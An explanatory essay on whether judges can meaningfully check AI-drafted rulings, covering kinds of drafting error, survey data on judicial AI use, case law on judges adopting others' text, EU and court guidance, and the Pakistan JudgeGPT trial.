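# Can judges check AI-drafted reasoning, case after case?

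## How AI drafts reach a judge, and what can be wrong with them

Law clerks (lawyers, often recent graduates, who work for a single judge), staff attorneys and interns help judges write rulings by researching the law, summarising the evidence and preparing drafts. Sometimes the lawyer for one side supplies a text for the judge to adopt. In the past few years, people have also begun using language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for this work. An AI draft is any text from a language model that a judge may adopt in a ruling, whether a paragraph, a summary or a whole decision. Courts that allow AI drafts rely on a human check to keep the decision a judge's own. But a judge who has seen forty-nine acceptable drafts from a tool may not check the fiftieth, or may check it and miss what is wrong.

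### One ruling and four ways in

In an invented case, a warehouse worker sues a storage company for unpaid overtime. The state's wage law gives workers two years to sue, counted separately from each payday, or three years if the employer knowingly broke the law. The company asks the judge to throw the claim out as too late. Its lawyer files a brief and a proposed order, a ruling that one party's lawyer drafts for the judge to sign. The worker's lawyer files an opposing brief and the transcript of a deposition, in which the company's payroll manager answered questions under oath before trial. All of this becomes part of the record, which is the evidence and filings on which the judge must decide the case.

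A law clerk in the judge's chambers picks up the file and starts a draft. The clerk copies the history of the case from the company's proposed order, which the company's lawyer wrote with a chatbot. The clerk asks an AI research service about the law on late claims and pastes two paragraphs of the answer into the draft. The court administration's summariser cuts the deposition from 180 pages to one. The judge reads the nine-page draft, agrees that the worker should lose, asks a chatbot to tighten the last section, reads it again and signs. The ruling carries only the judge's name, and nobody in the building could say for certain which sentences came from a model.

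The simplest of these routes is for the judge to prompt the AI directly. In Spain, the judiciary's governing council opened a disciplinary file on a magistrate who had uploaded a whole case to ChatGPT to draft a ruling and forgot to delete the questions, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). Most uses that judges describe in public are lighter. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, told the ABA Journal that she uses AI for case timelines, transcript summaries and suggested questions for the parties, and added, "Some of it is junk, right?" Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reported that another magistrate judge, Anthony Porcelli of Florida, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a point that had just come up.

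Judges are less aware of AI use in work that reaches them through a clerk or intern. When Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, asked US federal judges how others in their chambers use AI, some said they did not know. One judge used no AI tools but received research findings from a spouse who did, a situation that a policy for chambers staff would not cover.

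Tools supplied by the court are spreading fast. Judges in the courts and tribunals of England and Wales now have Microsoft Copilot on their eJudiciary platform, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026). In Brazil, the National Council of Justice (CNJ) lists 157 AI projects in 43 courts in its *Mapeamento de projetos e iniciativas de inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), most of them begun in 2024 or 2025. Official tools are attractive partly because they give courts more control. A year earlier, the CNJ's *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* noted that judges and staff could draft rulings with public text generators without their court directing or recording the use. Spain's Instruction 2/2026, as summarized by the Universidad de los Andes, lets judges use only systems that the public administration supplies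 and the judicial council can audit. An official tool can still produce a poor draft. In New York's courts, *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out, approval means that a tool is technologically safe to use, not necessarily that it suits a particular task.

Judges who avoid AI themselves still receive AI-drafted text from the parties. Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt cases, that people filed in two Californian counties in 2026. One federal judge, who carries between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at a time, told Jaitley and colleagues that chambers would probably not spot invented cases in a lawyer's brief unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. A dense, polished filing also seems to be poor evidence of a sound one. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that, in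 a sample of federal complaints, those with signs of AI drafting contained markedly more citations than the rest, but judges dismissed them more often, at a rate of 61.1%. That rate doesn't measure how accurate the citations were, because people without lawyers bring many of these suits and weak claims may explain some of the dismissals.

### Why fluent text can be wrong

The reason lies in how a language model produces text. Developers train the model on an enormous body of writing so that it can assign a probability to each possible next word (strictly, word fragment) based on the text so far. The software selects a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, thousands of times for a long draft. Legal prose suits this procedure because so much of it follows fixed forms. A typical American case citation has two names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a law report, a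 page and a year, and a model can produce a perfectly formed citation to a case that doesn't exist. Ordinary sentences can also be fluent and false. "The notice was adequate" and "the notice was inadequate" are equally good English, and the outcome of a case may depend on which is true. Many legal tools therefore add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in a chosen set of documents and passes them to the model with the question. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) calls the result an "open-book" answer. This reduces invention, but the model can still misstate a passage that the search correctly found.

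### Five kinds of error

Readers have to look in different places to find the resulting mistakes. In the table, an authority is a statute, rule or earlier decision that a writer cites to support a legal statement.

| Error | In the overtime case | What a reader must open |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation: an authority, or a quotation from one, that does not exist | The draft relies on *Dunmore v. Halley Freight*, which no court ever decided | A legal database, to look for the case; for a quotation, the decision itself |
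| Misdescribed authority: a real authority, cited for a point it does not support | A real decision on late contract claims appears as the rule for wages | The decision, at the cited page and for some way around it |
| False statement about the record | In the draft, the payroll manager denied knowing of any unpaid hours; on page 41 of the transcript the manager admits it | The transcript or exhibit |
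| Omitted argument or exception | The three-year deadline for knowing violations is missing | Both sides' briefs and the full text of the statute |
| Faulty inference | The draft correctly dates the first underpayment to four years ago, correctly gives each payday its own deadline, and then dismisses the whole claim, last year's wages included | Often nothing new: the reader has to work through the draft's own premises |

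A clerk who looked up every citation in the overtime draft and compared every factual statement with the transcript would cover the first three rows but not the last two. The omission is especially hard to catch because nothing in the draft indicates it. A reader would find it only by knowing the worker's brief beforehand or opening it afterwards.

The more visible errors have already reached signed rulings. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew orders that contained made-up quotations, misstated outcomes and nonexistent allegations, and a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree that relied on fake case law, the ABA Journal reported. One judge who answered Jaitley and colleagues had a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question; 10 of the 11 cases in the AI version were fake. Another judge had heard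 from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. These two accounts are anecdotes about unnamed tools, one of them second-hand, and they don't show how often such errors occur.

An experiment by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, illustrates the less visible kinds of problem. Rodriguez had presided over a challenge to a Texas election law with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of trial transcript. After chambers had written the relevant ruling in the traditional way and published it, Rodriguez used a document-review platform called Merlin to see what a model would produce from the same material. The prompt was limited to findings and legal conclusions on one claim, that a restriction on paid canvassing around mail-in ballots violated free speech. Merlin used Claude 3.5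 Sonnet to produce 1,685 summaries of the documents and then to write a 12-page answer from those summaries.

Only two or three of the twelve pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other provisions of the law and with parties who were not challenging the restriction, some of whom the court had already dismissed from the case. On standing (whether a plaintiff has suffered the kind of harm that entitles it to sue), the answer listed general ways organisations can qualify but did not settle which of these plaintiffs could challenge this restriction. The parties also disagreed about how strictly the court should review the law. The answer applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test that the plaintiffs wanted and that the judge had also applied. Rodriguez suspected that it did so simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If that is right, the draft reached the correct standard for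 a legally irrelevant reason, and a judge who compared only the results would not have noticed the problem.

A longer, more specific prompt did much better, yielding accurate examples of cancelled events and reduced canvassing. But it asked for conclusions "showing how" the provision had limited the plaintiffs' speech, which left no natural place for evidence that it had not. The judge acknowledged having to include some factual assumptions in the request. This was one judge working on one case, and the vendor has since added newer models that may well stay closer to the question. But the user writes the request, and a reader who sees only the finished draft cannot tell whether the request presupposed its answer.

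### How many judges use these tools

The most reliable figures on use come from the United States. Jaitley and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, worked with the New York City Bar Association to survey federal judges. They listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, randomly selected 502 in proportion to the size of each group, and emailed them a short questionnaire in December 2025. They received 112 replies. Daniel Linna, one of the study's leaders, believes it is the first survey of AI use based on a random sample of federal judges, according to Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*.

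Of the federal judges who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. 22.4% did so weekly or daily, including 5.4% who did so daily (LawNext, *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work*, 2026). Research tools built for lawyers were more popular than general chatbots: 38.4% had used the AI research features of Westlaw, a legal database, and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. The most common task was legal research, at 30.0%, followed by document review, at 15.5%. When judges were reporting on others in their chambers, the figures were 39.8% for research and 16.7% for document review. Only 1.8% of judges, two of 110, said they used AI to draft documents for filing in a case, such as orders and opinions.

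Taken at face value, these answers mean that AI entered the judges' rulings mainly as research that a person wrote up, and seldom as finished text. But the answers are somewhat unreliable. In reply to a later question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", although fifteen of them had already named AI tools they used at least occasionally. The judges may also well have underestimated how much their clerks and interns used AI, since they were reporting other people's habits.

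The judges had no common rule on AI use in chambers. A third permitted their staff to use it (including 7.4% who also encouraged it), 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. These labels are loose. One judge who formally prohibited AI let clerks use it for research on Westlaw, while another who permitted and encouraged it did not let staff use it to generate the content of orders. On training, 45.5% said their court administration had provided none, and another 15.7% were unsure. About three-quarters of the judges who were offered training took it.

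The 22% response rate limits what the survey can show. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way for a question that splits the judges evenly, but that margin covers only random sampling error. It holds only if the 390 judges who did not reply resemble the 112 who did. The true share in the sample would be 14% if none of the 390 had ever used AI and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is believable, and the direction of any bias is hard to guess, since enthusiasts may be keener to answer and users may prefer not to disclose their use. The 61.6% is therefore best read as a description of those who replied. Only six appeals judges replied, too few to support conclusions about them as a group. The survey does establish that dozens of sitting federal judges use these tools, under widely differing house rules.

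In a UNESCO survey from late 2023, 44% of judicial professionals, including prosecutors, said they used ChatGPT in their work, and fewer than one in ten had received any guidelines, according to DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026). ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* records only a little over 500 replies from 96 countries. That is about five per country, too few for national estimates, and the data are three years old. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 American state and federal judges in late 2025. All 13 used generative AI, but they were known early adopters. Some used it to summarise long filings or draft written work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*.

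### Two kinds of repetition

As use grows, the same judge receives AI drafts repeatedly. One tool may produce drafts for many different cases, such as an overtime case on Monday and a custody dispute on Tuesday. Or one argument may recur across many similar cases, as when a hundred workers sue the same storage company and every ruling contains the same paragraph on the two-year deadline.

Reusing one AI-drafted paragraph in many rulings carries a different risk from drafting each ruling separately. Suppose that a tool makes a serious mistake in 2% of what it writes. If the mistakes are independent, a judge should expect about two bad drafts in a hundred separate ones, and the chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.98^100). If a single paragraph goes into a hundred rulings, the average is still two bad rulings, but there is a 98% chance that none of them contains that mistake and a 2% chance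 that all of them do. Checking separate drafts requires the judge to stay alert a hundred times for errors that are rare and turn up in different places. One careful reading of the shared paragraph could protect every worker, provided that somebody does it and also notices any worker whose facts do not fit.

The person reading an AI draft can also go wrong, in ways that psychologists have named. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over other available evidence, as when the clerk reads page 41 of the deposition, which contradicts the summary, and still trusts the summary. Automation complacency is a drop in monitoring of a machine that has so far been reliable, as when the clerk stops checking the deposition after enough good summaries. Anchoring is the influence of a first figure or answer on a later judgement. It can affect even a judge who distrusts the tool and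 reads everything, if the judge saw the words "too late" before opening the worker's brief.

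## Setting the standard: what makes a decision the judge's own

Judges were signing text written by other people long before language models existed, and losing parties have often challenged this in higher courts. The resulting case law is the closest thing courts have to an existing standard for AI drafts. It covers officials who rely on their staff and judges who copy from the lawyers in the case.

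### Adopted words before AI

The leading American case on relying on staff, *Morgan v. United States* (1936), grew out of a dispute over commissions on cattle sales. In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture signed an order capping what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. An examiner had taken the testimony, and an acting secretary had heard the lawyers' arguments. The agents alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read any of the testimony or arguments, and knew the case only from conversations with employees. In the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear".

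Hearing, in this sense, includes reading. Hughes accepted that staff could collect, sift and analyse evidence, and that lawyers could argue in writing. But the law gives weight to an official's findings only because it assumes that the official considered the evidence, so whoever makes the decision has to "consider and appraise" it. The Court did not decide whether the Secretary had done so. It sent the case back so that the agents could try to prove their allegation.

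The Secretary testified to having dipped into the record and read the agents' briefs. When the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the justices declined to examine how the Secretary had reached a conclusion. They struck down the order because officials who had argued the government's side had also prepared the findings, and the agents never had a fair chance to answer them. In a later round in 1941, the Court said that lawyers may not probe the Secretary's private reasoning, just as they may not probe a judge's. American law thus requires decision-makers to consider the evidence but makes it very hard for outsiders to find out whether they did.

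The U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) dealt with a judge who had let the winning side draft the findings of fact. Bessemer City, North Carolina, had hired a man instead of Anderson, a woman, to run its recreation programmes, and she sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a memorandum explaining why she had won and asked her lawyer to expand it into full findings. The city objected to the lawyer's draft in detail, and the judge then issued a final version.

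An appeal court read those findings with extra suspicion because of how the judge had obtained them, and reversed. The Supreme Court restored Anderson's win. It held that even findings a judge adopts word for word are the court's own, and that a higher court may overturn them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that the higher court is firmly convinced of a mistake. The justices also saw no uncritical copying in this case, noting that the judge had supplied the framework and that the final text differed considerably from the lawyer's. LLRX's *Cut and Paste Opinions* (2015), a collection of rulings on the subject, reproduces the passage.

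English judges reached a similar result with more visible discomfort. Kingsley Napley's *Court of Appeal criticises first-instance judgment for “plagiarism” of Counsel’s closing submissions* (2013) recounts that IG Markets, a trading firm, had sued a father and son called Crinion over large debts on their accounts. The trial judge took the Word file of the firm's closing argument, made some changes and circulated it as the judgment. UK Human Rights Blog's *Electronic plagiarism?* (2013) explains that this was a problem because the judge appeared not to have engaged with the losing side.

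On appeal, the Crinions challenged only the copying. Their lawyers argued that nobody could know whether the judge had thought independently, so what mattered was the impression the judgment gave, according to The Irish Times' *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*. Lord Justice Underhill called the method "thoroughly bad practice" but rejected the claim that the judge had not assessed the case independently, and the Crinions lost again. New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013) reported the rule that a judge may make extensive use of a lawyer's text, even for the reasoning that decides the case, with proper acknowledgement. But the judge must make clear that they fully considered the other side's arguments and applied their own judgment. *Justice Shortchanged?* (Chong, 2022) argues that the losing party has grounds for complaint whether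 or not the judge acknowledges the source.

The same month, the Supreme Court of Canada considered the point on a larger scale in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013). A boy had suffered brain damage at birth when his mother's uterus ruptured, and a trial judge had held three doctors, a nurse and a hospital liable for about $4 million. Of the judgment's 368 paragraphs, the judge had copied 321 almost word for word from the family's written argument and written 40 himself. The other seven mixed copied text with his own, by ABlawg's count.

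The provincial appeal court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court of Canada disagreed. Courts presume that a judge is impartial. In a passage quoted in BC Injury Law's *The Long Tradition of Judicial Copying*, the Supreme Court said that copying rebuts that presumption only if a reasonable, well-informed observer would conclude from it that the judge had not engaged with the case or decided it independently. The trial judge had rejected some of the family's arguments, changed the damages they asked for and stated his final conclusions in his own words.

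The Supreme Court then turned to the merits and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. The judge had misunderstood the evidence about one of the doctors. The nurse and the hospital should not have lost either, because nobody could have delivered the baby in time even if the nurse had reacted faster. The Court upheld only the finding that one obstetrician had not properly explained the risk to the mother, so most of the decision was wrong even though it was the judge's own.

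### What copying proves

Copying shows where a judge's words came from, but it is weak evidence of whether the judge thought about them. In *Andre v. Bendix*, a 1985 ruling in the LLRX collection, the trial judge had adopted about 54 of the 55 pages of the winner's brief, including its spelling mistakes, and had cited numbered "Facts" that appeared nowhere in the decision. The appeal judges were certain that the judge had read the brief, because the adopted version differed from it in some 94 places. They still sided with the party that had lost at trial, because they considered the judge's findings inadequate. A judge can read a text closely enough to correct typing errors and still miss its substantive faults.

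Copying does hide the judge's reasoning. In *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young* (1990), the same appeal court objected that a judge who adopts a whole brief does not reveal which arguments were persuasive or why the contrary ones failed. In *Bright v. Westmoreland County* (2004), another federal appeal court distinguished findings of fact, which a party may propose, from the opinion that explains the outcome. The court said an opinion should show the parties that the judge "actively wrestled with their claims", and it would not condone one copied from the winning side. Maine's highest court set aside a judgment in 1983 because the judge, without giving any reasons for the decision, had asked the winner's lawyer to write the findings. The evidence was long and partly conflicting, and the lawyer could not have guessed how the judge had weighed it.

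These precedents fit AI drafts only in part. A model has no client, which removes one worry about copying, unless a clerk pastes in a passage from the company's proposed order. But the city in *Anderson* could read the proposed findings and object to them, and the Crinions could compare two documents. Litigants rarely see an AI draft or the request that produced it. If appeal courts presume that a judge thought independently unless the evidence shows otherwise, and the losing party has no evidence, the presumption will nearly always hold. The presumption may suit an appeal court deciding whether to undo a finished case, but it gives little guidance to a judge who wants to know how much checking is enough.

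### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tool as well as the person using it. Annex III classes as high-risk those systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. This describes most research and drafting tools that companies might sell to courts. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely administrative uses from the high-risk category, such as removing names from published judgments. It adds that AI may support judges but that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that Brazil's judicial council has adopted a comparable scheme, which bans some uses by courts, such as predicting reoffending from personality traits, and attaches safeguards to others that it classes as high-risk.

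A system on the European list can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One way to qualify is to perform only a preparatory task. The developer makes the initial assessment and must document it. The transcript summariser in the overtime case, which cuts 180 pages to one, could decide the outcome even though its task sounds preparatory. This would happen if the summary left out the payroll manager's admission on page 41 and the judge read only the summary.

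Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first named in any EU law. They doubt that the duty falls on the right party. Developers must make awareness possible, while the organisation that uses the system, here the court, must assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. Yet research traces automation bias partly to motivation and working conditions, which a developer does not control, so an on-screen warning will not help much if a judge has too little time to review each ruling.

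Enforcement is also difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that proving automation bias affected a decision would often require knowing what the decision would have been without it. They suggest that the technical standards now being prepared should refer to current research on how people work with AI. There is still some time to do this, because the 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

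The EU's Court of Justice has already ruled, under a different law, that a step described as "preparatory" can itself be a decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person wanted to know how the agency had arrived at the score. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect someone, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank decided. In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal. Treating the score as preparation would have left a gap, since the bank had made the decision but only the agency could explain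 it.

SCHUFA concerned lenders and credit scores, and it is an open question how far it applies to a judge with a draft ruling. It is still useful for the underlying idea that a person who formally has the last word may not be the one deciding. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether this is true of a judge. A judge who adopts 98 of 100 drafts may be signing whatever arrives, or may have accepted 98 good drafts and caught the two bad ones.

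### What courts tell their own judges

Court guidance is more practical, and most of it starts with personal responsibility. The guidance for England and Wales, revised in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and tells them always to read the underlying documents. It discourages using AI to find new information that a judge cannot verify independently, but accepts that AI may be a useful reminder of material the judge would recognise as correct. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, permits experiments with AI, recommends that users independently verify everything it produces, and cautions against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases.

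A duty to verify what a model produced does not cover omissions, such as the missing three-year deadline. The English instruction to read the underlying documents protects better against these, because the judge must read the worker's brief whatever the draft contains. It also takes the most time, and may cancel much of the saving that made the tool attractive.

In California, the duty to check AI output depends on who is using the tool and for what. Under a statewide rule from 2025, any court that allows generative AI must have a policy requiring reasonable steps to verify its output and correct errors. That requirement covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. A separate standard recommends similar steps to judges who are deciding cases, but does not bind them. Respect for judicial independence explains the difference, but it leaves the weaker duty where a mistake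 could do the most damage. In *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, Browning (2025), a retired appeals judge, found that several other states' highest courts had adopted policies for judges and staff, in varying detail. Browning also found only two judicial ethics opinions on AI as of spring 2025, and writes that recognition of a judge's duty to be competent in technology is in its infancy.

The international texts are more general. The Council of Europe's ethical charter on AI in judicial systems dates from 2018, before the current chatbots, but one of its principles applies well to them. It says that legal professionals should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result, and should remain free not to follow it in the particular case. UNESCO's guidelines for courts and tribunals, from December 2025, treat AI as an aid to human judges and include human oversight among their principles.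 All five bodies leave the decision with a person, but none sets aside the hours that person would need to make it.

Kralik (2026), in *Keep humans on the bench*, describes a pilot in Los Angeles of Learned Hand, a program that reads the case documents and writes the first draft of a tentative ruling. Court officials stress that judges must review and edit the drafts. Kralik, a retired judge of the same court, still objects, because California law says that judges "hear" and decide cases and must be people, which Kralik takes to mean that they have to do the reading and analysis themselves. The company's chief executive compares the program to a law clerk. Kralik replies that a judge can train a clerk in a particular approach, get to know that clerk's work and reassign one who does it badly. ADR Services, a private arbitration provider, has a much stricter rule than the courts. Its arbitrators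 may not delegate factual findings, legal conclusions, credibility assessments or the drafting of the award to AI.

Kralik's objection is strongest on accountability. It is weaker on drafting, because judges have long signed drafts by clerks, and *Morgan* allowed staff to sift and analyse evidence. It is harder to say what a judge must contribute for a signed draft to count as the judge's own decision.

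### Control that responds to reasons

Philosophers have worked on a similar question about weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that a human pressing the final button is not enough for control. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions. The tracking condition requires the behaviour of the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. The tracing condition requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and appreciates their own responsibility for the results.

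Tracking depends on whether the ruling would have changed if the relevant facts had been different. Suppose the payroll manager had admitted knowing about the unpaid hours, but the draft reported a denial. If the judge would have signed the same ruling as after a true denial, the decision did not respond to a fact on which the deadline depends. Tracing fails if the judge does not know that the summariser can leave out an answer, or assumes that the clerk has compared the summary with the transcript while the clerk assumes that the judge will.

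The tracking condition is too weak for a court as it stands. A very good drafting tool might respond to all the right facts and legal reasons by itself, so its output would meet the condition even if the judge signed without reading it. That could be acceptable for a braking system, but a litigant is entitled to a judge's decision. Meaningful human control over a ruling should therefore mean that the decision responds to the judge's own reasons and can be traced to a judge who understood it. The opposite is nominal review, where a human signs off but could not have changed the outcome, either because they did not read the draft or because they could not tell whether it was sound.

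Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, doubts that rules can reliably produce more than nominal review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to disagree with the algorithm, and some required their involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued from experiments and field studies that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the human in charge. When something goes wrong, that person is blamed rather than those who built or bought the tool.

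One reply is that drafts are easier to check than the predictions behind much of Green's evidence. An official who sees a defendant's predicted 30% risk of reoffending can't look up the right answer, but a judge can look up a case or open a transcript. This is a good reply for invented citations and false statements about the record. It is much less convincing for omitted arguments, and it doesn't apply when a judge has no time to open the transcript.

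Defenders of oversight can also point out, correctly, that the law requires a judge, so a court cannot drop the human check, and that judges make mistakes without AI too. Neither point shows that a particular tool is fit for use. A court that defends a tool by citing human error should compare the rulings its judges make with the tool against those they make without it. Green, who was not arguing for full automation, proposed shifting the burden to agencies, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. Johann Laux similarly suggested, in a 2023 article on institutionalised distrust, designing oversight on the assumption that the overseers can fail as well.

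Green's objection is persuasive against any rule that consists only of an instruction to review, but weaker against one that specifies what the reviewer must have, provided somebody verifies that the reviewer has it.

### A test in four parts

The case law and the philosophy can be combined into a test. A judge who adopts an AI draft has made the decision only if all four of these conditions hold:

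1. The judge has the authority to depart from the draft.
2. The judge has access to whatever is necessary to judge it.
3. The judge has the time and competence to use that access.
4. The judge has reasons of their own for the result.

Judges usually have formal authority, since no court in the examples above obliges them to accept a draft. But that authority can weaken in practice. If a court asked judges to explain in writing why they rejected a draft, but not why they signed one, signing would be easier. Kralik wants courts to guarantee that no judge has to use such a program at all.

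The judge needs access to more than the draft and the sources it cites. In the overtime case, the judge would need both briefs, the full statute and the transcript. The prompt typed into the tool may matter too, as Judge Rodriguez's experiment with a leading prompt showed.

Time is the easiest condition to check with arithmetic. At two minutes a page, reading the 180-page deposition takes six hours. A judge with twenty minutes for the whole case can read at most ten pages of it, and someone has to choose those ten well. Competence means knowing the relevant law and the tool, including roughly where the tool tends to go wrong.

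A judge's reasons need not be original to be the judge's own. A judge may adopt the draft's explanation after testing it against the losing side's best argument, but should then be able to explain without the draft why that argument fails, and to name a fact that would have changed the result. Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a judge can do this, and *Morgan* suggests that American courts will not let them ask. They can inspect the other three conditions, and a court administration can do so before the first draft arrives. A judge who lacks any one of those three is unlikely to have reasons of their own.

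In another example, a different worker sues the same storage company over wages from more than five years ago. The AI draft dismisses the claim as too late even under the three-year deadline. The worker's brief argues that the deadline should not have started running, because the company had hidden the hours. The judge has read both briefs, knows this area of law well and has set aside an hour. The judge opens the statute and the payroll exhibits and finds that every payslip listed the hours the company had counted, so the worker could have seen the shortfall each payday. A payslip without those hours would have let the claim proceed. The judge changes two words and signs. The ruling meets the standard even though a model wrote almost every sentence.

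The nine-page ruling in the first overtime case does not meet the standard, even if the judge edits it heavily. Suppose the judge rewrites the opening, removes a page of repetition and makes sixty other changes. The judge is free to reject the draft, so the first condition holds. But the transcript is in a system that the judge cannot open from home, and there are eleven more rulings to finish that evening. The judge has only the one-page summary, which reports that the payroll manager denied knowing about unpaid hours. If someone asked the next morning why the three-year deadline did not apply, the judge could only look in the draft, which does not mention it. The edits would prove that the judge read the draft, as the 94 changes did in *Andre*, but they would not make the decision the judge's own, even if the worker deserved to lose for some other reason.

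## Dividing the work: what to hand over, and when to read the draft

Which parts of the work the model does, and whether the judge has a view of the case before reading the draft, both affect what a later check can find. A judge who asked a tool only to correct grammar has less to verify than one who asked it who should win. In the overtime case, a judge who has already read the worker's brief will notice that the draft omits the three-year deadline.

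### The JudgeGPT experiment

The largest test of courts handing work to a model took place in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial of JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers built with the country's Federal Judicial Academy. The 1,559 volunteers came from 118 districts and made up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. In the trial, 1,197 judges received the tool and a course on using it in court work, 180 received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

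JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with retrieval-augmented generation over 128,292 judicial opinions and 943 statutes. Footnotes in each answer let the judge open the retrieved passages. The course on the tool had six 90-minute evening lectures with assignments. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting, and learned to compare the answers with the sources. The lecturers recommended editing and summaries as valuable, low-risk uses. They warned against broad legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because a model is especially likely to invent things when answering them.

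The course greatly increased use of the tool. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had the tool but only the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. In a follow-up survey, 55% of the group without JudgeGPT also described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, so the experiment compares judges with more AI to judges with less.

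On average, 40% of a judge's conversations in the chat logs were broad legal questions, 17% were requests to improve existing text, 15% were requests for new text, and about 8% were questions about how to rule on particular facts. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" In a separate classification by apparent intention, judges appeared to hand over a central part of the job, such as choosing the outcome or writing the reasoning, with little guidance in 18% of conversations. They asked the tool to criticise a piece of legal reasoning in only 1.5%. The course on the tool led judges to use it more for editing and summaries and less for broad questions, as the lecturers had intended.

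The effect on the courts' output is harder to determine because Pakistan publishes case statistics by district, not by judge. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated the share of each district's judges who had taken the first course, in March 2024, and found that districts with a larger share closed more cases that year than before. At the median share of about 20%, they estimate 1,848 extra cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. Judges with the tool did not report working longer hours.

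There are several reasons to doubt the size of this effect. The lottery assigned judges, not districts, and a district's share also depended on how many of its judges had volunteered. Nationally, courts closed 3.3 million cases in 2023 and almost 5 million in 2024, a jump far too big for the tool to explain, and large districts may have contributed more to it than small ones. The data also appear to contain an error, because a summary table gives the share of trained judges an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, and a share cannot exceed 1. If those values went into the calculation, a few extreme districts could account for much of the result. The estimate stayed positive, however, when the researchers left out one region at a time. It was also positive, though less precise, when they used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of the share.

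The comparison of the three groups also has a weakness. According to the experiment's design document, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), both smaller groups came entirely from 580 judges who signed up late, while most of the largest group had signed up months earlier. When the researchers counted only the late registrants, who had all gone through the same lottery, the effect of the tool and its course on frequent AI use fell from 13 percentage points to about 8, and an effect of that size could be due to chance. The gap in logins is probably too wide to be explained by when the judges signed up.

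### What its quality measures could not detect

Appeals per thousand closed cases fell by less than 1% as exposure rose, and the statistical evidence for any fall is weak. These appeals went to other judges within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts will take years to appear. The losing party also has to notice a mistake and be able to afford an appeal. If a worker without a lawyer loses because the ruling leaves out the three-year deadline, the worker may never learn that the deadline exists.

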